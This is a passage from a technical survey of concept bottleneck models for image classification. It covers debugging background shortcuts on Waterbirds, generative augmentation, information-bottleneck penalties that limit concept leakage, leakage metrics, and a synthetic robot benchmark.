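| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
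| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights remove only part of the correlation. They raise the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%, but about 88% of landbirds are still on land. If bird type and background were fully independent, both shares would be 74%.

The last step alters images with low weights, which usually show a typical combination of bird and background. CBDebug subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and usually squares them to get the probability of altering each image. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show flagged concepts. For the post-hoc model, it blends the image with a generated picture of a flagged concept, keeping 75% of the original. For example, it might add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water while keeping the same class label.

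These alterations preserve the class but may not preserve the concepts. A pasted patch can cover the beak, and blending in green bamboo can change the colour of a wing. Without concept labels, CBDebug cannot detect either problem.

### Results on the hardest groups

Enouen and Galhotra focus on worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The table gives percentages with standard deviations. ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that penalises the network for responding to patches that users have rejected.

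| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
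| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

CBDebug improves on the original model in all four columns, but the contribution from augmentation varies. On Waterbirds, augmentation seems to help PIP-Net. The post-hoc model gets its entire gain from reweighting and does slightly worse when augmentation is added, though its standard deviations are very large.

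With feedback from GPT-3.5, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra also used automated feedback on CelebA and ISIC. The CelebA task was to recognise blonde or dark hair, with gender as the misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting alone did better on both measures, with 53.3% and 73.9%. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, the score rose from 39.3 to 58.0 on a ranking measure where 50 is chance. Augmentation alone lowered it to 18.6.

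Ordinary retraining often replaced one background concept with another. On Waterbirds, the post-hoc model's five most important concepts for waterbirds originally included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After removal and ordinary retraining, the top five included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, all the top concepts described birds. On CelebA, however, "granite" and "mirror" were still among the top concepts for dark hair.

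For the post-hoc model, CBDebug retrains only the final linear layer, so the concept scores don't change. If the score for "hooked seabird beak" responded to water before retraining, it still does afterwards. The retrained model gives less weight to concepts named after backgrounds, but its bird concepts can still depend on the background. PIP-Net is a better test of whether CBDebug can remove that dependence, because CBDebug retrains the whole network in that case.

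*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) also found that removing concepts without retraining is risky. On Waterbirds, deleting the weights of background concepts raised accuracy by 40 points for landbirds on water backgrounds, but lowered it by 23 points for waterbirds on land and 53 points for waterbirds on water. Retraining with only bird concepts improved worst-group accuracy by 6 to 13 points. Ordinary retraining may have worked better here because the model had no background concepts left to switch to.

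Another option is to discard the affected images. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that discovered concepts such as "green circular patch" in ISIC images, where coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. The researchers used these concepts to filter out images with patches, then retrained the classifier. Before filtering, inserting a patch into correctly classified images of malignant lesions caused an error in 74.9% of cases; afterwards, it still did so in 59.9%.

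### Generating new images of the same subject

Pasting and blending can only recombine existing pictures. In *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate new images that keep the subject of a photograph and change its surroundings. They built the method for ordinary classifiers, not concept bottleneck models. They use "salient concept" to mean whatever defines the class, such as the ladybird in a photograph of one on a leaf, rather than a labelled attribute.

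The system first needs an embedding that describes the subject but not the scene. General-purpose embeddings do not separate the two well. For example, DINOv2, a widely used image network, produced embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.83 for a photograph of a fly and the same photograph with the fly removed.

Zhao and colleagues train their embedding model with a margin loss, which depends on the angles between an image's embedding and a direction for each class. During training, they add a fixed margin to the angle for the correct class. Suppose an embedding lies 40° from the correct class and 50° from the nearest wrong one. Ordinary training would count this as correct. With a margin of 20°, the loss uses 60° for the correct class, so training keeps moving the embedding closer until the real angle is well below 30°. This brings embeddings of the same class close together, so they vary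 less with scenery.

Neither the margin loss nor RECEM's gradient reversal removes scenery that the whole class shares, such as the marsh behind a marsh bird. The margin loss also discourages the model from encoding attributes that vary within a class, such as plumage differences between males and females, even though a concept encoder would need them.

A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, then receives this embedding and a text prompt written by the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The prompts place the class in various scenes. Zhao and colleagues generate about five images for each real one and discard the 10% that match the prompt least and the 10% that match the original subject least.

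On six datasets of similar-looking classes, the average gain over the best competing method was 0.91 points with one image network and 0.55 with another, or 0.73 overall. On CUB, the first network reached 89.7%, compared with 86.6% without extra augmentation. Gains were much larger, about 6.5 points each, on two datasets with many rare classes. The margin loss matters, since replacing the embedding with one from an ordinary classifier lowered accuracy on one of these datasets, iNaturalist, from 74.0% to 66.2%.

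They also trained classifiers on five CUB photographs per class and tested them on Waterbirds.

| Group | No extra augmentation | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 43.7% | 54.9% |
| Landbird on water | 43.4% | 56.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 36.2% | 45.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 35.9% | 47.7% |

The average is 5.7 points higher than the best competing method's. Most of the gain appears on both matching and mismatched backgrounds and probably comes from recognising the birds better. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to weaker reliance on the background, but the original classifier was almost equally accurate on both kinds of background, so it had little reliance to reduce.

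### Changing one concept and keeping the rest

A concept encoder can be stable under flips and background swaps without detecting the concepts themselves. For example, it could recognise a blue jay and output the standard list of blue-jay concepts, even if the bird's crown were yellow. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 38,400 generated images of birds in which one attribute has changed and the rest of the bird stays as close to the original as possible.

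An image generator asked for "a blue jay with a yellow crown" often produces an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images from the same noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early in generation, they average the two processes wherever the two are similar. They then gradually let the processes separate and discard the second image. Another AI model and human checkers remove failed attempts.

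People recognised the new attribute in 94.0% of cases, compared with 45.7% for the best concept-based model, a concept embedding model. An independently trained concept bottleneck model recognised it in 40.8%. In almost half of the images, this model still predicted the attribute that had been replaced, although its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 96.7%. In one example, a model predicted exactly the same concepts for a yellow-crowned blue jay as for a normal one.

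Background swaps and consistency losses cannot stop an encoder from inferring concepts from the species alone, because such an encoder already makes consistent predictions when the background changes. Training would also need images in which a concept changes while the species stays the same, with concept labels changed to match.

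## Minimal concept bottleneck models: penalising whatever is not the concept

Almudévar and colleagues propose the minimal concept bottleneck model, which penalises everything in a concept's representation that the concept's own label does not explain. It therefore needs neither altered images nor labels for the nuisance features. This approach is more general than a background swap or a consistency loss, which protects the representation only against the changes someone chose to make.

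### Sufficient but not minimal

Let Zⱼ be the representation of concept j, Cⱼ the concept's true value and X the image. The usual concept loss falls as Zⱼ predicts Cⱼ better, so training increases the mutual information I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ). Zⱼ is sufficient if it contains everything X reveals about Cⱼ, but the loss does not limit what else Zⱼ contains. Almudévar and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary concept bottleneck models have no bottleneck, even when the layer has only one unit per concept.

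Because the model computes Zⱼ from the image alone, the information in it splits into two parts:

I(Zⱼ;X) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

The first part is information about the concept, and the second is what the representation still reveals about the image to someone who already knows the concept's value. In the earlier example with two species, the soft score for "red wing" carries 1.81 bits about the image, of which 1 bit is about the wing colour and 0.81 bits are the excess.

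A sufficient representation is also minimal if the excess is zero. Minimality is stricter than the absence of task leakage, because it also rules out extra information about the photograph's exposure or the colour of the bird's head. The representation may still help predict head colour, but only as well as the true wing colour does.

### The information bottleneck

The idea of keeping only relevant information comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999). In one of its examples, a transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than a recording and still preserves the words, but it is the wrong summary for a listener who wants to know who is speaking. Relevance therefore has to be defined by a second variable, such as the words or the speaker's identity.

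For a signal X, a summary Z and a relevant variable Y, the method minimises

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term rewards compression and the second rewards relevant information. At β = 0 the best summary is the same for every signal, and it becomes more detailed as β grows.

The two terms overlap, since relevant information is also information about the signal. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, therefore penalises only the excess, I(Z;X|Y), which equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). For the same relevant variable, this changes only the weights:

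I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y) = I(Z;X|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y)

The excess has the advantage of a natural target of zero. If it is 0.81 bits, the model could drop 0.81 bits without losing anything relevant. The total, I(Z;X), does not show how much the model could drop, because some of that information has to stay.

The minimal concept bottleneck model uses the same kind of penalty as Fischer, but with a separate relevant variable for each representation. For the "red wing" representation, that variable is whether the wing is red. The species counts as irrelevant here, even though the model as a whole has to predict it.

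### From bits to a squared distance

Nobody can compute I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) exactly for photographs, so the model minimises an upper bound on it. The derivation has three steps.

A minimal concept bottleneck model first makes the encoder's output random. For an image x, the network computes a number fⱼ(x), then draws Zⱼ from a normal distribution with mean fⱼ(x) and variance σ². The noise limits how well the label predictor can distinguish nearby values of Zⱼ.

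The excess can then be written as an average distance between two distributions:

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = average of KL( p(zⱼ|x) ‖ p(zⱼ|cⱼ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. p(zⱼ|x) is the distribution of the representation zⱼ for one image, and p(zⱼ|cⱼ) is its distribution across all images with the same concept value. If the two always match, zⱼ contains no information about the image beyond the concept value.

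The second distribution is unknown, because it depends on every image in the data. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple prediction of the representation from the concept alone, q(zⱼ|cⱼ). A mismatch between this prediction and the real distribution can only increase the average, so the result is still an upper bound. Fischer derives the same bound and calls the prediction a backward encoder.

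If q is a normal distribution with the same variance and a fixed mean m(cⱼ), the divergence becomes

(fⱼ(x) − m(cⱼ))² / (2σ²)

This penalty is a squared distance from a target that depends only on the concept's label. Suppose the target for a present concept is 3 and the variance is 1. An output of 2 gives a penalty of (2 − 3)²/2 = 0.5, as does an output of 4, while an output of 4.5 gives 1.125. The table compares this penalty with the ordinary concept loss, assuming that the concept score is the logistic function of the output.

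| Output for a present concept | Concept score | Concept loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.125 |

The concept loss always decreases as the output grows, but it barely differs between 4 and 4.5. A model can therefore use that range to encode other information with almost no effect on the concept loss. The penalty significantly raises the loss for variation in either direction.

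Suppose half of all red-winged birds belong to a species with an output of 4 and the other half to a species with an output of 2. The penalty for each bird is 0.5 nats, so the bound is 0.72 bits. The noisy representation carries roughly 0.49 bits of information about the species, because the distributions for the two species overlap. If both outputs move to 3, the penalty and this excess information are both zero.

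This would also remove the leakage from the digit-parity experiment. Both concepts were always false there, so every output would have the same target. An encoder that reached that target would give odd and even digits the same representation without any rounding.

### What the penalty cannot remove

The penalty falls to zero only if the encoder can determine the label from the image. Suppose the target is 3 for a present concept and −3 for an absent one, and the concept is present with probability p given the image. The output with the lowest expected penalty is then 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3. This is 2.4 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 0.5, where the penalty is 4.5 for either label.

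The representation therefore still encodes the model's uncertainty, so some task leakage remains where uncertainty predicts the class. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset with this property, in which outputs near 0 would still identify the class whose concept is impossible to determine.

The penalty also does not improve grounding. It defines the concept by its label, and a CUB label describes the species rather than the photograph. If a forked tail is outside the frame, the target for "forked tail" is still 3, and the encoder can reach it only by recognising the bird in some other way. An encoder that identifies a blue jay and outputs the standard list of blue-jay concepts could have no excess information on ordinary CUB photographs, but it would still fail on a blue jay with a yellow crown.

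### A defined value for interventions

The prediction q(zⱼ|cⱼ) also determines how to set zⱼ during an intervention. Koh and colleagues replaced logits with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training values, but these describe only the range of those values and may not be typical of birds with or without red wings.

In a minimal model, the prediction gives the distribution the representation should have for each value of the concept. To correct the model when a bird's wing is red, someone can set the representation to 3, the value to which training has moved the outputs for red-winged birds. Suppose the label predictor adds 0.5 to a species' total for each unit of this representation. Correcting an output of −2 to 3 then raises the total by 2.5. If the 95th percentile in a standard model were 8, correcting −2 to that value would raise the total by 5, even though few red-winged birds have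 a value that high.

Removing the excess information also makes corrections cleaner. Citing this work, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that when a representation holds leaked information, setting it to a new value can change more than the person intended. Almudévar and colleagues regard a value defined by the concept as a principled basis for intervention, unlike a chosen percentile.

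The benefit is limited because the label predictor gets the right value for the concept but no information from outside the concept list. Even after a person corrects every concept, the label predictor can be no more accurate than the best predictor given only the true concepts.

### Hidden features in MPI3D

Almudévar and colleagues measure the excess with an uncertainty reduction ratio, the percentage of the uncertainty about a feature that disappears when the representation is known. If a hidden feature has six equally common values, the uncertainty is 2.58 bits, and a representation that leaves 1.86 bits has a ratio of 28%. The ratio ranges from 0%, when the representation provides no information about the feature, to 100%, when it determines the feature completely.

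The test needs labels for features that the model never saw as concepts. MPI3D provides these labels for images of a robot arm with objects that vary in properties such as colour, shape, size and position. The researchers can train a model on some of these properties and treat the others as nuisance features. Almudévar and colleagues report on the nuisance features that help to predict the class as task-related nuisance.

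For task-related nuisance, the ratio was 28.1 in the standard concept bottleneck model and 43.2 in the concept embedding model. The higher ratio is consistent with the embeddings' greater capacity. The minimal model's ratio was 0.0 with the strongest penalty.

Task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, probably because the labelled concepts do not determine the class. The near-perfect accuracy would then have depended on hidden properties that the penalty removed. A strong penalty does not by itself discourage the model from learning the concepts, since the squared distance from a target set by the label is in effect a second concept loss.

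A model can be 99.9% accurate even when 72% of the uncertainty about these properties remains, because a class can depend on only part of a property. If the class depends on whether an object is red or some other colour, the model does not need to tell blue from green. The ratio still includes uncertainty about blue versus green, so it does not show how much of the information needed for the class has leaked.

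The effects were much smaller on CUB and AwA2, probably in part because both datasets assign the same concept labels to every image of a class, so even a partial list of concepts narrows down the class considerably. MPI3D lacks this link, which makes it a much clearer test of what the penalty removes and of the drawbacks of removing it.

### A bottleneck that rewards class information

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the same theory and reports the opposite effect on accuracy. Like the work of Almudévar and colleagues, it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its objective, which training maximises, is

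I(h;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ)

Here h stands for the network's hidden features, Ĉ for the model's concept outputs and Y for the class. The objective rewards concept outputs that depend strongly on the hidden features and predict the class, and penalises the total information these outputs carry about the image.

The true concept values do not appear in this formula. In practice, the researchers replace the first term with the ordinary concept loss, which does use the labels, and the second with the ordinary task loss. They then handle the penalty in two ways:

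- The *estimator* version adds β times an estimate of I(X;Ĉ) to the loss. The model adds random noise to each concept logit. For each image, the estimator compares how probable the noisy output is given that image with how probable it is across a random sample of other images. If the two probabilities are similar, the output reveals little about which image the model has seen.
- The *bounded* version has no separate term for I(X;Ĉ). It multiplies the concept loss by 1 − β and rewards a higher entropy of the concept outputs, which the researchers calculate from the size of the noise.

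They added these penalties to six kinds of concept model. The table shows results on CUB before and after adding the estimator version. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is the oracle impurity score, for which lower is better.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 95.6 → 95.1 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 4.3 → 2.6 |
| Hard, independent | 95.6 → 95.2 | 64.4 → 69.1 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
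| Soft, joint | 95.6 → 95.8 | 70.8 → 72.6 | 4.7 → 2.0 |
| ProbCBM | 95.6 → 96.2 | 71.8 → 73.4 | 4.3 → 2.6 |
| IntCEM | 95.4 → 95.9 | 75.9 → 77.3 | 8.7 → 6.1 |
| Autoregressive | 95.6 → 95.0 | 76.1 → 77.4 | 3.9 → 2.7 |

Task accuracy rose and impurity fell in every model, while concept accuracy changed by about half a point in either direction. The two hard rows are difficult to interpret because, according to an appendix, all the trained models pass unrounded concept predictions to the label predictor. The joint hard model's gain in task accuracy disappears in another table of five-run averages, where its penalised version reached 64.7%, slightly below the original.

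On AwA2, task accuracy mostly changed by less than half a point, and sometimes it fell. On aPY, a dataset of 32 classes of everyday objects and animals, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the ordinary classifier's 86.6%. The stronger models on aPY gained about a point or less.

The penalty also made interventions more effective. The researchers corrected groups of related concepts in random order and averaged the task accuracy over the number of corrected groups. For the soft joint model on CUB, this average rose from 54.4% to 64.6% with the estimator version and 65.6% with the bounded one. On AwA2 it rose from 84.8% to about 92%. The original model's accuracy dipped midway through the corrections, while the penalised models improved steadily.

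They also replaced some CUB concepts with random ones and repeated the test. With 32 random concepts, the penalised models still had higher averages, at 51.2% and 52.9% compared with 46.1%. With 64, they fell slightly behind, at 29.3% and 30.5% compared with 32.1%. The researchers see this greater sensitivity as useful because two concept lists could be compared by how well the penalised model responds to interventions on each.

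### Did the penalty cause the gains?

Several results suggest that the penalty on I(X;Ĉ) is not the main reason for these improvements. If β controlled a bottleneck, raising it should remove more information and eventually reduce accuracy. The researchers tried six values from 0.1 to 0.9, but task accuracy for the estimator version on CUB stayed between 72.4% and 72.9%, and they called the comparison inconclusive.

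The penalties reduced the estimated information I(X;Ĉ) for IntCEM, as intended, but increased it for the soft joint model, whose impurity score fell by more than half. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* attributes the increase to a flaw in the original soft joint model, which it says compresses so hard that it discards useful features. This may be right, because I(X;Ĉ) includes correct information about the concepts. But the increase means that the largest fall in impurity did not come from carrying less information about the image.

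The bounded version gave nearly the same results as the estimator version, although it has no explicit penalty on I(X;Ĉ). Both versions have noise in the concept logits, which the original models lack. Noise blurs small differences between images, so it could reduce leakage on its own. Testing a model with the noise but neither penalty would separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalties.

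The paper also proves that the penalised model has a tighter upper bound on its error for new images if β < 1/(2√(2NA)), where N is the number of training images and A is at least ln(2√N). With the 4,796 training images of CUB, β would have to be below about 0.002. The experiments used 0.5, so the proof does not cover them.

### Why one penalty costs accuracy and the other does not

The objectives differ most in what they treat as relevant. In the objective of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the 0.81 bits of species information in the score for "red wing" raise both I(Ĉ;Y) and I(X;Ĉ) by 0.81. With β = 0.5, the reward is 0.81 and the penalty is about 0.41, so the model scores better if it keeps the leak. This holds for any β below 1, and the largest value tested was 0.9. Such a penalty can remove information about the photograph's exposure, which does not help predict the class,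 but it gives the model no incentive to remove information about an unlabelled marking that does.

For the minimal model, the same 0.81 bits are all excess. Keeping them still lowers the task loss, so a weak penalty may not remove them either. A penalty strong enough to outweigh that benefit does remove them, as evidently happened in the MPI3D result, which comes from the strongest penalty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* does not test an equivalent setting. The two papers thus agree that compression need not reduce accuracy while useful leakage survives, but only Almudévar and colleagues report what happens once that leakage is gone.

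Differences between the datasets widen the gap. On MPI3D, hidden properties help determine the class, so a strict penalty is bound to reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses all 112 species-wide concepts for its accuracy results on CUB. Their true values identify the species, so a model can in principle lose all its leakage and still classify every bird correctly.

The researchers tested an incomplete list by removing the half of the CUB concepts that were most informative about the species, then measured impurity again. For the soft joint model, the oracle score rose from 4.7 to 16.3 without the penalty and from 2.0 to 13.2 with the estimator version. The penalty still lowered the score, but by far less than shortening the list raised it. The paper gives no task accuracies for these shorter lists, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy, if any, was lost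 in reducing impurity.

Espinosa Zarlenga measured accuracy on shorter versions of the CUB concept list. Models whose training limits task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy than the others as concepts were removed. He uses this result to argue that some leakage is worth keeping. It also fits the fall on MPI3D, since in both cases how much removing leakage hurts performance depends on what the list leaves out.

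The baselines also differ. On MPI3D the baseline is already 99.9% accurate, so a penalty has almost no room to improve accuracy but can still reduce it. The soft joint model in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* started at 70.8% on CUB, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary classifier. With that much room to improve, the gain from more stable training or less overfitting can easily outweigh the loss of a little useful information.

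That starting point of 70.8% is low partly because the model was trained for only 100 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes, the same model without any penalty reached 79.5%, and the estimator version reached 81.0%. The penalty still added 1.5 points, but longer training alone added 8.7 points to the model without it. Concept accuracy barely changed over the extra 900 passes, rising from 95.6% to 95.7%.

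## Measuring leakage, and a model that scored near zero

The two penalties are hard to compare partly because the researchers measured extra information differently. The uncertainty reduction ratio requires labels for features outside the concept list, and the oracle impurity score in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* measures only whether concepts contain information about one another. Parisini and colleagues propose two scores, one for each kind of leakage, that require only the usual concept and class labels.

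### Concept-task and inter-concept scores

The concept-task leakage score of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class, so the score is the share of that uncertainty that the predicted concept removes beyond what the true concept removes. If the predicted concept reveals less about the class than the true concept does, the difference is negative and the score is set to 0. Parisini and colleagues treat this case as poor concept learning rather than leakage.

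The inter-concept leakage score compares two different concepts, i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

A model's overall scores are the averages over all concepts and all pairs.

Suppose half of all birds have red wings, half have forked tails, and the two are independent. The class is simply whether the tail is forked. A model gives these scores:

| Red wing | Forked tail | Score for "red wing" | Score for "forked tail" |
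|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| no | no | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Every score is correct when rounded. But the score for "red wing" fully determines the class, even though the true wing colour gives no information about it, so CTL is 1 for that concept. CTL is 0 for "forked tail", which makes the average 0.5. The two scores share 1 bit of information, and their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the first term of ICL is 1/√2 = 0.71. The true concepts share no information, so ICL is also 0.71.

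Inter-concept leakage only makes sense for two different concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's printed formula, I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) > I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ), uses the same concept throughout, so no model can satisfy it. The right-hand side equals H(Cᵢ), the total uncertainty about the concept, and no prediction can contain more information about the concept than that. A caption in the same paper names two concepts, which is evidently what he meant.

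The normalisation also affects what leakage the scores detect. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adopts both scores but divides the difference I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) by the entropies of the predictions alone. Suppose two true concepts always occur together, so they share 1 bit, and the model adds the same extra bit to both predictions. Each prediction then has 2 bits of entropy, all of it shared. The original score is 2/2 − 1/1 = 0, so it misses the extra bit, while the modified score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

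Real concept scores are continuous, so mutual information must be estimated. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger nearest-neighbour method. In outline, it places every image on a plane, with one variable on each axis, and measures the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then counts the images within that distance on each axis separately. Closely related variables give low counts, because images that are close on one axis are usually close on the other.

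### Do the scores predict anything?

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against interventions. They gave a trained model's label predictor the true value of every concept and compared its accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true values. A gap means that the model's label predictor had learned to rely on something other than the concepts.

Two soft models trained on images of simple 3D shapes show why accuracy is not enough. Both predicted the concepts and the classes almost perfectly. The model trained with λ = 0.1 had no gap, while the one trained with λ = 0.01 had a gap of 67 percentage points and clearly higher leakage scores.

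Across eight dataset versions, the correlation between the concept-task score and this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On CUB it was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the inter-concept score and 0.44 for the oracle impurity score. The concept-task score beat the oracle score on all eight versions. The inter-concept score did slightly worse than the oracle score on three of them, although Parisini and colleagues write that their scores beat it on every dataset.

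Parisini and colleagues also propose that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are higher, or if one is higher and the other about the same, with enough repeated measurements to rule out chance. Their evidence for this rule comes from models that represent each concept by a single number. They acknowledge that the intervention gap does not measure leakage in concept embedding models, where a model that leaks more can also respond better to interventions.

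### Other measures

CTL and ICL measure concepts one or two at a time, so they can miss information encoded across several of them. In the earlier classifier for cats and dogs, "fur" and "tail" are true of every animal. Suppose the "fur" score is 0.95 if the animal faces left and 0.90 if it faces right, and the "tail" score is the same as the "fur" score for cats and the other value for dogs. If direction and species are independent and evenly split, neither score alone gives any information about the species or the other score. CTL and ICL are therefore both 0, even though the two concept scores together always identify the species.

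Conditional information, I(Y;Ĉ|C), would detect this code, because it considers all the concepts together. Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate it with their decision trees. Makonnen and colleagues use the identity

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

and train two classifiers. One predicts the class from the true concepts, the other from the true concepts and the model's predictions. The average cross-entropy of each on test data estimates the corresponding term. If the first classifier has a loss of 0.81 bits and the second a loss of 0, the estimated leakage is 0.81 bits. Overconfident probabilities would distort the losses, so Makonnen and colleagues first rescale them to match how often each classifier is right.

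They tested the estimator on artificial data in which some input features determine the true concepts and the rest leak into the predicted ones. As they moved features from the second group to the first, the estimate usually fell, as it should. Boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results. The test checks only whether the estimates change in the right direction, so their size could still be wrong. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This can happen because an imperfect classifier's loss is higher than the entropy it is meant to estimate. If the second classifier's loss is too high by more than the first's, the difference between the two losses is too low.

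The oracle impurity score from *Towards Robust Metrics* needs 12,432 small networks for CUB, one for each ordered pair of its 112 concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the score varied widely when they repeated the measurement on the same model. The score was also well above zero for hard models, which by construction cannot leak.

The niche impurity score measures how well each concept can be predicted after removing the representations most closely tied to it, averaged over all concepts and over different removal thresholds. A score of 0.5 means chance, and 1 means that the remaining representations still reveal the concept. Parisini and colleagues also report very high scores for hard models here, and lower scores for models that leak more. One likely reason is that the score does not subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so a correct prediction of "black back"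 counts as impurity if it helps predict "black head".

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage by comparing a classifier given the model's concept predictions with one given the true concept labels. It adds concepts one at a time, least relevant first, and records how much higher F1 is with predictions than with true labels, counting negative gaps as 0. F1 is an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. The score is the average gap divided by the largest possible average. Suppose that as two concepts are added, true labels give F1 values of 0.5 and then 0.8, while predictions give 0.9 both times. The average gap is 0.25 and the largest possible is 0.35, so the score is 0.71. Both classifiers are linear, so they could not use the code in the "fur" and "tail" scores.

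### A benchmark with a known rule

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built datasets for which they wrote the rule that maps concepts to classes. CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed, but with real datasets like CUB, it is hard to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the labels or concept list.

The main task is to tell apart two kinds of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two basic forms, such as a round or square head. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. Robots with more than 16.5 points are usually Glorps. The labels are a little random near the threshold, so a model that identified every feature correctly would be right 99% of the time.

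One version of the concept list is incomplete in a way that real lists often are. The robots' feet come in ten subtypes, five pointy and five flat, but the training images contain only six of them. The model gets one concept for each of those six, as if annotators had listed what they saw, but no general concept for "pointy". In the test images, 40% of the robots have feet of an unseen subtype. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the list does not cover the feature with the most weight in the rule.

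An ordinary classifier reached 88% on this task. The standard concept bottleneck model reached 77.6%, and 85.7% after the researchers corrected concepts wherever a correction seemed likely to change the prediction. With a concept list that included "pointy feet", the model reached 92.0% after the same corrections.

A second task, checking whether a Sudoku board is valid, has a complete list of concepts by design, one for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The order of the models is reversed on this task. At a target accuracy of 99%, the standard model could decide 79.8% of clearly legible boards without human help, while the ordinary classifier could decide only 2.6%.

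### The energy-based model

Skirzyński and colleagues trained four kinds of concept model on the robots with the incomplete concept list and computed both leakage scores from Parisini and colleagues, using one training run of each model. The energy-based model scored near zero on both.

The last two columns of the table come from a different test, averaged over ten runs. They give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where the researchers intervened. The researchers either replaced the predicted concepts with their true values or rounded the model's own predictions to 0 or 1. Rounding corrects nothing, so any loss of accuracy means the model had been relying on something besides the rounded concepts.

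| Model | Concept-task score | Inter-concept score | Own predictions, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model has a network that assigns an energy to each of three pairs: the image and the class, the image and the concepts, and the concepts and the class. The energy is a number that is low when the two fit together. The model then searches for the class and concepts with the lowest weighted total. In this experiment the weights were 1, 1 and 0.01, so the concepts barely affected the predicted class. The weights change to 0, 0 and 3 only when someone intervenes, and the model then predicts the class from the concepts.

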